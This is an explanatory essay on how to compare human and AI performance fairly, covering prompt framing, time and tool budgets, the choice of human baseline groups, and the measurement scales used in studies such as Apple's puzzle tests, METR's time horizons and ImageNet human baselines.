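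The critics are right that comparing a model's probabilities with a person's answers isn't a matched test, because the person still has to understand the question and answer it. Probabilities are useful for finding out what a model knows, but experimenters who want to compare its score with a person's should ask both the same question. For deployment, the model's answers matter more than its probabilities because most users see only the answers.

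Stronger models don't escape the effects of test conditions either, as GPT-6 Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

### How answer options shape the result

Some images look meaningless to people, but an image network confidently labels them as familiar objects. Researchers often cite these images as evidence that networks see very differently from people. But the network has to choose one of its labels, whereas a person can call the image nonsense.

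Zhou and Firestone therefore gave people labels to choose from in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019). In most of their experiments, people had to guess a machine's answer. The table covers the experiments with one set of 48 images. Its right-hand column gives the share of images for which people picked the network's label more often than chance.

| Options and question | Images with above-chance agreement |
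|---|---|
| The network's label or a random one | 94% |
| The network's first or second choice | 71% |
| All 48 labels, guessing the network's answer | 79% |
| All 48 labels, answering "What is this?" | 81% |

One image is a golden blob that the network labelled a bagel. People can choose correctly between "bagel" and "pinwheel" from the colour alone. To choose correctly between "bagel" and "pretzel", the network's second choice, they need the image to look more like a bagel. Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably couldn't have named the objects in most of these images without some idea of the options.

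The rows don't measure equally strong agreement, because chance is 50% with two labels but only about 2% with 48. An image would count as showing agreement even if only 10% of people chose the network's label from the full list. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and ran five more experiments. They found much weaker agreement, which depended on the images and the design of the experiment, and no agreement for some well-known ways of generating such images.

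Zhou and Firestone showed that a person's "nonsense" and a network's "bagel" aren't answers to the same question, but not that people recognize a bagel in the blob. An experimenter could test both learners more evenly by giving each a "none of these" option. A network trained without that option would need a rule for choosing it, such as when its confidence in every other label falls below a threshold.

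Practice may also have affected the results. When people matched eight labels to eight images that looked like television static, they became more accurate from trial to trial. Zhou and Firestone suggest that people were getting used to the images. But all eight images stayed on the screen, so people could also have improved by ruling out those they had already chosen.

Even a yes-or-no question can leave out a reasonable answer. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) used sentences such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by "Did the man hunt the deer?" They scored "no" as correct, and by that standard people answered only 13.3% of questions of this type correctly. Most readers presumably take the deer to be what the man hunted and don't fully revise that reading.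 But the sentence is also compatible with the man hunting the deer, and participants couldn't answer "it doesn't say".

### When examples remove the novelty

A good argument against giving a model generous examples is that the test is no longer new if they contain the difficulty the experimenter wants to test. After a few solved sentences like the one about the keys, a learner might notice that the inner verb always agrees with the second noun. Following that rule, the learner could produce "holds" without knowing which noun is the subject. The rule would fail on "The keys near the cabinets that the man holds are red", where the second noun is "cabinets".

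The Italian students practiced on every type of sentence in the test, so they could have picked up such a rule too. A model that sees a few nested examples therefore has no obvious advantage over them. But then neither the students nor the model face an unfamiliar structure, so the result only shows how well they perform after practice.

Amouyal and colleagues reduced this problem by giving 31 models worked examples that showed the format but contained none of the seven structures being tested. People completed two practice items, then answered one question about one test sentence, so they had no chance to improve over a long series of test sentences.

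One of the nested sentences was "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", with the question "Who did the student like?" People answered 32.3% of such questions correctly, and GPT-5 answered 98% correctly. The model's advantage therefore doesn't depend on nested examples in the prompt. Some of the advantage may come from the presentation, since people saw one word every half second and couldn't go back.

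GPT-5 did much worse on sentences that are easy to misread at first, such as the one about the deer. At a low reasoning setting, it averaged 46.8% on four types of these sentences, compared with 25.8% for people. The same worked examples preceded both kinds of sentence, so its difficulty wasn't simply a failure to understand the format.

Other evidence from the same year suggests that models could still struggle with deeper nesting. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models on sentences with up to six nested clauses. For three models without extended reasoning, accuracy fell from about 80% with one clause to between 24% and 52% with six. As the nesting deepened, these models' accuracy on implausible sentences, such as "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", also fell further behind their accuracy on plausible ones. They apparently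 relied partly on what usually happens in the world.

Madhusudan and colleagues also ran a small pilot with 24 human volunteers, each of whom saw only one sentence so that they wouldn't get used to the format. But only three people saw each sentence, and there was only one sentence of each kind at each depth, so a single odd sentence could easily distort the human results.

### Varying the framing for both learners

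It is better to give people and models the same series of framings, and measure the loss under each (the score on easy items minus the score on hard ones), than to settle on one fair amount of help. The experimenter needs different volunteers for each framing, because people can't forget what they have practised, and should start the model afresh each time. The losses below are invented.

| What both learners get | People's loss | Model's loss |
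|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 25 | 40 |
| Instructions and solved easy items | 20 | 15 |
| Instructions and solved hard items | 10 | 5 |

An experimenter who trained people on hard items but gave the model only the question would compare a 10-point loss with a 40-point loss and conclude that the model was far more brittle. When people and the model get the same framing, the model loses 15 points more than people with only the question, but 5 points less under either of the other framings. Most of the model's original loss disappears once it has easy examples, which suggests it had mainly misunderstood the task. The further improvement from hard examples could mean that it learned the structure or found a shortcut. The experimenter can check by adding items on which the likely shortcut gives the wrong answer.

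Researchers should also vary the wording of the prompt, since a model may do badly with one version by chance. Amouyal and colleagues gave each model eight prompts, combining two sets of instructions with four orders of the examples. Researchers could give volunteers different wordings too. The studies of tweets and memory varied the framing only for the models, so they can't show how much people's answers would have changed.

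Identical framing may still help one learner more than the other. In a *Communications Psychology* paper, Yax, Anlló and Palminteri gave people and language models the same prompting strategies on reasoning problems and found that the two responded differently. An experimenter can therefore also compare the learners with each under the framing that suits it best. This comparison is better for claims about competence, as long as the experimenter chooses the framings on separate practice items. Someone who tries a hundred prompts on the test itself will find one that works partly by luck. For the deployment question, the right framing is the one the driver or the model would get in use, even if another would produce a higher score.

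Recording the order of the answers and reporting the first few separately also helps. Without such a record, Lampinen could not have found that the students began near chance. When people get feedback, their average over 540 sentences reflects their growing familiarity with the test, so their first answers come closer to measuring how they handle something new.

Published results should report all of these conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to report any differences between the AI evaluation and the human baseline test. For the nested sentences, that would have meant reporting that the students had 40 practice trials per session and constant feedback, while the network had neither.

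## Matching time, effort and tools

An experimenter can give a model a volunteer's instructions almost word for word, but a time limit is harder to copy. If volunteers get five minutes for a puzzle, a model given the same limit might write fifty pages of working on fast chips but only five on slow ones. Its score would then depend partly on the hardware.

Five quantities could take the place of time, and each suits a different purpose.

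| What both learners get the same amount of | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Deployment, when the job has a deadline | Depends on the hardware |
| Reasoning tokens (the text a model writes while working out an answer) | Comparing models, or one model at several levels of effort | People have no such unit |
| Attempts | Deployment, when someone can check answers cheaply | Rewards lucky guesses, and people remember their earlier tries |
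| Actions | Learning, when the learner has to explore, as in ARC-AGI-3 | Ignores all the thinking between actions |
| Money | Deployment, when someone must choose which learner to pay | Prices change even when ability doesn't |

None of these suits the mechanism question well, because a brain and a network given equal time or money may not reach the same stage of processing. Vision scientists have tried to match the stages more closely by showing people pictures very briefly.

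### Pictures seen for a fraction of a second

Small, deliberate changes to a photograph can make a network mistake a cat for a dog, although people still see a cat. Researchers often cite these adversarial images as evidence that networks are brittle. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people would still classify such images correctly if they saw them only briefly.

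"Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans" used image changes that fooled ten networks at once. Some of the networks had an added layer that blurred the picture away from its centre, as the eye does. Each of 38 people saw pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a fifth of a second of random patterns to interrupt further processing. They then chose between two answers, such as "cat" and "dog". They had more than two seconds to respond, so the experiment limited viewing time but hardly limited decision time.

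People made more mistakes on the altered pictures, but any clutter might have had that effect. As a control, the researchers flipped the same changes upside down before adding them to the pictures. Of the 35 people who judged cats and dogs, 22 did worse with the original changes than with the flipped ones. The average difference was clear for cats and dogs and for two vegetables, and borderline for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05).

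In another condition, neither answer was correct. A person might have to choose "cat" or "dog" for a picture of an aeroplane that had been altered so that a network would classify it as a dog. People chose the answer the alteration favoured more often than chance, so the alteration did more than make the pictures harder to see.

Elsayed and colleagues say that the changes generally didn't fool people who could look for as long as they liked. Their evidence for this is weaker, since they mainly invite readers to look at the pictures and report an email survey of 13 participants about a spider that hurried viewers often took for a snake. They suggest that feedback and lateral connections in the brain might protect an unhurried viewer. Alternatively, unhurried people might be just as vulnerable to other alterations that nobody can find by studying these image-recognition networks.

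In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) used viewing time to grade the difficulty of 4,771 ordinary photographs. Online volunteers saw each photograph for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds, and then chose from 50 object names without a time limit. Seven people saw each photograph at each duration. A photograph's difficulty was the shortest duration at which most of them recognized the object.

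Nearly all the pictures in the two standard collections they sampled were easy by this measure. On the hard ones, most networks' accuracy fell steeply. In a smaller laboratory test, people with 10 seconds to look were almost perfect even on the hardest pictures. The grading gives unhurried people some advantage, because a picture counted as needing 10 seconds only if most online viewers recognized it in that time. The scale would exclude pictures that people can't recognize however long they look.

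Even among people, viewing time was hard to keep the same. When it was meant to last 17 milliseconds, accuracy was about half as high in the laboratory as online, probably because many home monitors showed the picture for nearly twice as long as intended.

Mayo and colleagues point out that most image networks have no direct equivalent of viewing time, since they process a picture once from the first layer to the last. Pictures that people needed longer to recognize also tended to be harder for a network by three other measures. The network learned them later in training, reached its final answer in a later layer, and misclassified them after smaller alterations. But together these measures put a picture in the correct one of three difficulty groups only 47.7% of the time, so none of them could substitute for viewing time.

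### Hurried and unhurried people

A person who sees each picture only briefly is probably a better match for a network that processes it once than a person given more time, so brief viewing is useful when the question is about mechanism. The match is inexact because a brain can do a lot of processing in 63 milliseconds, and the mask may not stop all processing afterwards.

People given longer to view a picture get more information as well as more time to think, because after about a quarter of a second they can move their eyes and examine another part of it. Letting a model enlarge parts of the image and process them again would match this more closely than extra computation alone.

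When a comparison is meant to predict performance in deployment, the time limit should match the job's. If a pedestrian steps out at night half a second before the driver must brake, the driver has half a second to notice, and a detector running at 30 frames a second has 15 frames. Letting the driver study still photographs for 10 seconds each would overstate how well the driver copes at night.

Hurrying people can also make them look more brittle. Suppose, with invented scores, that unhurried people get 95% on easy pictures and 90% on hard ones, while hurried people get 80% and 45%. The drop from easy to hard pictures grows from 5 points to 35, although both groups know the same amount about objects. The 2018 comparison of distorted pictures showed people each picture for only a fifth of a second, and so did the 2021 one, as Mayo and colleagues note. The best models of 2021 had therefore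 overtaken hurried people, but the result doesn't show how they compared with unhurried people.

### Tasks that take hours

On longer tasks, which learner does better can depend on the time limit. In 2024, the AI evaluation organization METR released RE-Bench, which tested human experts and AI agents (models that can run commands and act on the results) on the same seven problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster.

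| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts were narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours, spread over several attempts | The experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

The experts overtook the agents somewhere between two and eight hours. Someone who read only the first row would conclude that agents were far better at this research, but the last row supports the opposite conclusion. Experts presumably spend much of the first two hours understanding the problem, while an agent can try something within minutes. The experts' scores then kept improving for longer than the agents' did.

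These agents used models from 2024, so the crossing point is out of date. Better agents should stay ahead for longer, and might never fall behind on problems of this size. METR later addressed a related question by measuring how long a task agents can complete. A comparison at any fixed limit can still mislead when one learner starts faster and the other improves for longer.

The last row also mixes total time with the number of attempts. A learner given 32 hours in one stretch can build on its earlier work, while one given four separate eight-hour attempts has four chances to start well. An experimenter who reports total time should state how the learner could divide it.

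### Apple's growing puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that models trained to reason at length failed completely once puzzles became large enough. They used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length.

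The models had up to 64,000 tokens for each answer and no tools. They handled small puzzles well, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a size that varied with the model and the puzzle. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help.

The researchers also compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models at equal token budgets. The ordinary versions gave shorter answers, so they could make more attempts. If one long answer uses as many tokens as ten short ones, and a short one is right 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of the ten is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The ordinary versions did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed on the hardest. This is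 a good way to compare two models, but counting a puzzle as solved when any attempt succeeds assumes that someone can identify the correct attempt.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the test measured limits on output. At about 10 tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Lawsen also cited a model that had stopped partway "to avoid making this too long". Several models did very well when asked instead for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate.

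The reply found a more serious error in another puzzle, River Crossing, where pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left together. Apple had scored models as failing versions with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

Apple's revised paper drops those River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks. It also answers the main objection about length. With eight disks, which need 255 moves, the first mistake typically came after about 40 moves, long before the models ran out of tokens. Lawsen concedes that most models failed well below the token limit, but thinks they chose to stop early. Stopping early can explain why a list of moves is unfinished, but not why it has an illegal move near the start.

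Lawsen's programming test doesn't settle the matter either. The Tower of Hanoi program is a standard textbook exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory. Writing the program shows that the model knows a method, but Apple tested whether it could carry the method out without error, so a model could easily pass one test and fail the other.

### How small errors look like a collapse

Accuracy can fall steeply without any sudden change in how a model works. If a model gets each move right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it completes L moves without a mistake is p^L.

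| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution at 99% per move | At 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

If a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, a graph of success against the number of disks would appear to show a collapse between five and eight disks, even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same.

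Some evidence supports this explanation. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in a random order so that a memorized solution wouldn't work. Accuracy collapsed again as the number of moves grew, but the curve fitted a build-up of small random errors. Shojaee and colleagues had argued against one version of this explanation because accuracy still collapsed when one model no longer chose its words at random, but a model can make small mistakes even without that randomness.

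However, a constant error rate doesn't clearly explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. It also doesn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning for the largest puzzles.

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) extended the test to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. They again found sharp falls in accuracy, often of more than 50%, and concluded that the models rely on brittle shortcuts, arguing that genuine reasoning would decline gradually. But they also give the formula p^L, which predicts a sharp fall for any solver that makes occasional errors. They define the point of collapse as the point where accuracy falls fastest, which every declining curve has. Their results are useful for showing where the models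 stop being reliable, but the shape of the curve can't tell us whether a model was reasoning.

### What later tests changed

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting from the current position. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so answer length doesn't fully explain the failures.

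Their River Crossing results were very different from Apple's. When given only solvable puzzles, the model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle takes 197 crossings, but they repeat a simple pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair returns. So a puzzle's size can be a poor measure of its difficulty, and a model that fails on a small puzzle won't necessarily fail on a larger one.

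In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) went much further with a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. In each call, the model received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return one move and the new position. The system rejected answers that were too long or badly formatted, and it accepted a move only when that move had three more votes than any alternative.

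If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one tempting wrong answer, the chance that a lead of k votes picks the right one is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote picks a wrong move about once in a billion, so the chance of any mistake over a million moves is about 0.1%. Without voting, a perfect solution would be practically impossible. The calculation assumes wrong answers are independent, which was only roughly true, as one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle.

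This result shows that the apparent limit depended on how the researchers organized the work. It doesn't show that the model could have found the strategy or kept track of the puzzle by itself, because the system did both for it. The effort was also very different, since the model gave at least three answers for each of a million moves. Equivalent help for a person would include written instructions, a puzzle that always showed the correct position, and several colleagues to vote on every move.

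### What a person without paper would have scored

Apple's researchers didn't test people, so their results can't show that models are more brittle than people on these puzzles. When most of us imagine a person solving eight disks, we picture someone with a wooden puzzle. The pegs show where every disk is, an illegal move is obvious, and the player can take it back.

Someone who had to dictate all 255 moves with their eyes shut would need to remember the positions of eight disks throughout. Most people would probably make a mistake long before the end, and they would then score zero under Apple's scoring. Even someone who got 99% of moves right would finish without a mistake only 8% of the time.

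The models in Apple's test were somewhere between these cases. They could reread everything they had written, much as a person can reread notes on paper, but they had no picture of the pegs unless they wrote one out, and nobody told them when a move was illegal. Each way of testing a person has a rough counterpart for a model.

| Person | Model | What success mostly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Dictates the moves with eyes shut | Lists the moves with no reasoning text | Keeping track of the position |
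| Has pen and paper | Can write reasoning before answering | Carrying out a long method carefully |
| Has the wooden puzzle | Sees the position after every move | Choosing good moves |
| Has a computer | Can write and run a program | Finding a method |

In the single-pass baseline in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had to give the complete solution without interacting with the puzzle. That baseline belongs in the first or second row, depending on whether the model reasons first. Comparing a person in the third row with a model in the second would mostly measure how much it helps to see the pegs.

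### Whether to allow tools

Shojaee and colleagues defend their ban on tools by comparing it to a mathematics exam, where software could do the integration but the teacher wants to know whether the student understands it. This is a good reason when the question is about unaided reasoning, as long as the people in the comparison work under the same ban. For the deployment question it is a poor reason, because a company that needs a long list of moves will let the model run a program.

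Besides saving time, tools can expand the set of problems that can be solved. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) argues formally that, for large enough problems, a model with external memory can produce solutions that a text-only model cannot produce within any fixed budget. For example, the list of moves for the 20-disk puzzle would take about 10 million tokens, more than 160 times Apple's limit, but a program of a few lines can print it. People face a similar limit, since writing the list by hand at five seconds a move would take about 61 days without a break.

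### Running the comparison

An experimenter should first decide which tools to allow, then give people and the model the nearest equivalents, unless the question is about deployment. If people get paper, the model should be able to write out its reasoning. If people can see the result of each move, the model should too.

The experimenter should then measure the loss at several budgets, far enough apart to show whether the order changes. For a long task, these might be half an hour, two hours and eight hours. Each budget needs its own volunteers, who know the limit in advance. Measuring people two hours into an eight-hour attempt would underestimate what they can do in two hours, because someone with only two hours would plan differently.

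Learners may also use less than their full budget. The models Apple tested stopped reasoning with tokens to spare, and a bored volunteer may leave after twenty minutes. The results should therefore include the time, tokens, attempts and actions each learner used, along with the amounts allowed. If a model stops early, the experimenter can ask it to continue and see whether its score improves.

Finally, the experimenter should state how much each correct result cost, including failed attempts and checking. Suppose a person charges $120 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time, while a model charges $2 per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time. If attempts are independent and checking is free, a correct result costs an average of 120 / 0.8 = $150 from the person and 2 / 0.1 = $20 from the model. If checking each answer costs $15, a correct result costs 135 / 0.8, or about $169, from the person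 and 17 / 0.1 = $170 from the model.

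## Choosing the people and scoring the loss

The person in the last example succeeded on 80% of attempts. A beginner might have succeeded on 20% and the best person in the trade on 99%, and an experimenter could call any of these "human performance". In the earlier notation, two people are nearly the same system, s, but have different prior experience, e. An experimenter who recruits volunteers is therefore also choosing how much prior experience to compare the model against.

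| People tested | Where their score is useful | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Novices at the task | Learning, when the model is new to the task too | Much of the score may reflect how fast they pick up the basics |
| Specialists | Deployment, when specialists would otherwise do the job | They may have practised on almost the same material |
| A random sample of adults | Claims about people in general | On skilled tasks, it mostly shows how many people have the skill |
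| The best of a group | Finding out whether anyone can still beat the model | The winner may have been lucky |

### Maintainers and contractors

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR measures a task's length by timing people on it, so the time horizon depends on who is timed.

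To see how much, they took five issues (recorded bugs and requests) that maintainers of one of METR's own code repositories had resolved in their normal work. They split one issue in two, which made six tasks. Outside contractors attempted four of the tasks, and maintainers graded the results from 0 to 1, where 0.75 or more meant they could accept the code.

| Task | Maintainer | Contractor | Contractor's grade |
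|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a plotting step that crashed | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1.0 |
| Add weights to a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| One half of the divided issue (the contractor had a slight variant) | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 |
| Write simple comments in 10 files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The lowest ratio comes from the code that maintainers wouldn't have accepted, so an acceptable version would presumably have taken longer. METR's contractors are skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they didn't know this repository, and some had to look up the tools it used. They also spent part of their time on the mechanics of the test. In recordings of other METR tasks lasting 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions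 or working out how to submit an answer.

Four comparisons are too few to give a precise ratio, but they approximate the human score missing from the driving example, that of a capable person without the relevant experience. The three models tested, all from 2024, were also new to the repository, and their success rates fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. The models failed the comment-writing task in about 30 attempts, although a maintainer needed only five minutes for it.

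The contractors are the better match for the learning question, but an imperfect one, because the models already knew the tools that the contractors had to look up. For deployment, the right comparison depends on who would otherwise do the work. A company with its own maintainers should compare the model with them. The best model in the study had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Dividing that by 5 to 18 gives 6 to 22 minutes of a maintainer's time. This correction is too large for most of METR's tasks, which need little background knowledge, but it might be about right for a company's own code.

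### Generalist doctors and hard cases

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) compared generalist physicians with MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors. Each started with a short case summary, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Park's *Better Than a Doctor* (2026), a Korean news report, adds that physicians without reference materials were right on 22% of the hard cases.

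In an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) recruited 17 primary care doctors and four hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience, and didn't let them look anything up. The doctors averaged 19.9%. Nori and colleagues chose generalists because the cases come from all over medicine, but acknowledge that such doctors might refer the more complex cases to specialists. They also ask whether the right comparison is with one doctor or with a hospital team.

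Testing specialists would show whether the system has a specialist's depth as well as a generalist's range, but their score depends on how cases are assigned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that medicine has ten equally common fields, and that a specialist is right on 70% of cases in their own field and 15% of cases in the others. A specialist who gets cases at random scores 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 15 = 20.5%, about the same as the generalists in the earlier study. If every case goes to the right specialist, the score is 70%. If a generalist assigns the cases and chooses the right specialist 60% of the time, the score is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 15 = 48%. Only the last figure takes into account the difficulty of working out which field a case belongs to, which the AI system also had to do.

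The hard cases may also be out-of-distribution for a family doctor, who mostly sees common illnesses. None of the patients in the earlier study was healthy or had a harmless complaint. A doctor who suspects the common illness first will usually be right in a clinic but often wrong on this test, so habits that work well in practice could explain part of the low score. The typical emergency cases suit generalists better, and on those the system led by 33 points instead of 47. But for a remote clinic with no specialist, generalists are the right comparison even on the hard cases.

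The best of the 21 physicians in the earlier study scored 41%, more than twice the average. Some of that gap was probably luck. Each physician completed about 36 cases, and if all 21 had a 20% chance of getting each case right, the top scorer would typically get about 33%. An experimenter who wants to know how good the best doctor is should use half the cases to pick the doctor and report that doctor's score on the other half.

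### Weak baselines

People's effort depends on how the experimenter pays them. METR paid its contractors for up to eight hours on a task, but their measured time horizon was only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues think this is artificially low, because the payment scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. METR therefore counts only successful attempts when it estimates a task's length, which introduces a different error. If five people finish in two hours and five others give up after six, the task counts as two hours long.

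The longest tasks often have no measured human time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that METR's newer collection has 31 tasks estimated to take eight hours or more, only five of which have human times measured by METR. Estimates can be far off. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors four programming tasks that annotators had expected to take less than 15 minutes, and the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had imagined an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code, so the gap is partly another case of the maintainer problem.

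Comparing a new model with old human scores adds further differences between the human and machine tests. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the commentator allenlimd criticizes another study of AI in medicine, by Brodeur and colleagues, for doing this in five of its six experiments. The physicians' scores came from earlier publications, with different cases and graders. In the remaining experiment, the AI and two physicians assessed the same emergency patients. The AI scored 67% at triage, against 50% to 55% for the physicians, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at admission, when the full results were available.

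Readers often can't check for such problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for developers to report how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. It also asks developers to justify comparing the model's average with anything other than the human average. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models against this standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few were missing from all three.

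### People who studied for the test

For years, the best-known human score in image recognition came from one person. ImageNet sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, including 118 breeds of dog, so people have to learn the classes before they can take the test. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes two people who did. One practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more and got 5.1% wrong. The other practised on 100, labelled 258 more and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning network that year, got about 6% of those same 258 wrong, so whether it had overtaken humans depended on which person it was compared with.

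For *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues trained five people much more thoroughly and also measured their loss on a new test set, ImageNetV2. The five, all co-authors, practised with immediate feedback on the groups they found hardest, such as terriers and monkeys. They wrote a guide to 431 of the classes and consulted it during the test. Each labelled 1,000 images from the original collection and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, which four of the co-authors had assembled earlier by closely following the original procedure. An answer counted as correct if it named anything in the picture that belonged to one of the classes.

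All 72 networks did worse on the new images, by 5 to 8 points. The people's scores changed by less than one point, and one person did slightly better. With 1,000 images in each set, chance could shift one person's loss by about two points either way, so the people may have had a small loss, but not one as large as the networks'. Memory doesn't explain the result. Three of the people had reviewed the test images more than six months earlier, but the two who hadn't seen them lost only 0.9 and 0.7 points.

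This is strong evidence that trained people cope better than the networks with a small natural change in the photographs, but weaker evidence that they learn better from equal experience. The new collection differs slightly from the one the networks trained on, but people learned to see from neither, and there's no obvious reason why everyday life should resemble one more than the other. However, a network that had trained on a billion Instagram images still lost 5.9 points.

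### One drop on several scales

In that study, people lost less by any measure, but often who loses less depends on the measure. For example, changing a test might lower people's accuracy from 95% to 90% and a model's from 80% to 65%. The odds in the table are the number of right answers for each wrong one.

| Measure of the loss | People | Model | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 5 | 15 | Model |
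| Errors multiplied by | 10 / 5 = 2 | 35 / 20 = 1.75 | People |
| Odds of a correct answer divided by | 19 / 9 ≈ 2.11 | 4 / 1.86 ≈ 2.15 | About equal |

Percentage points are the natural choice for deployment when every extra error is equally harmful. On 10,000 inputs, the change would cause people to make 500 extra errors and the model to make 1,500.

The ratio of errors matters when someone has planned for a particular error rate. A company with just enough staff to correct people's usual mistakes would need twice the staff after the change. But the ratio doesn't show the total number of errors, and the model still makes 3,500 to people's 1,000. It also makes very reliable learners look brittle, because going from one error in 10,000 to five is a fivefold increase.

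The odds are useful when the experimenter wants to separate ability from difficulty. In a common statistical model, a learner of ability a answers an item of difficulty d correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d))).

The odds are then e^(a − d), so making a test harder by δ divides everyone's odds by e^δ, regardless of ability. In the example, δ is 0.75 for people and 0.77 for the model, so the change was about equally hard on both. METR calculates time horizons with a similar curve, using the logarithm of the time humans take as the difficulty.

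That near-tie depends on the shape of the curve. Statisticians sometimes use the bell curve instead, which is almost the same in the middle but differs near 0% and 100%. On that scale, people lose 0.36 units and the model loses 0.46, about a quarter more. Four percentages aren't enough to determine which curve is right, so an experimenter should publish all four and say when the conclusion changes with the scale.

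The results of Shankar and colleagues include one comparison that depends on the scale and another that doesn't.

| Learner | Original images | New images | Points lost | Errors multiplied by | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (an older network) | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Best network | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
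| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The older network lost more points than the best one, but its errors and odds changed less, so which network was more brittle depends on the scale. Person D and the best network are easier to compare because they started with almost the same accuracy. When two learners start with the same accuracy, the one that scores lower afterwards has the larger loss on all of these scales. Where possible, an experimenter should therefore choose people and models with similar scores on the easy items.

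### Ceilings, guessing and wrong labels

A test that is too easy can hide a loss, which is called a ceiling effect. Suppose people are right 99.9% of the time on easy items and 97% on hard ones. Their accuracy falls by only about 3 points, but their odds of being right fall from 999 to about 32, a factor of 31. With 50 items of each kind, a typical person would get 50 easy items right and 48 or 49 hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Even a perfect 50 out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy as low as about 94%. The experimenter can use more or harder items, or also record how long people take, since they may slow down well before they make mistakes. Shankar and colleagues found that people were right more often on images they labelled within a minute.

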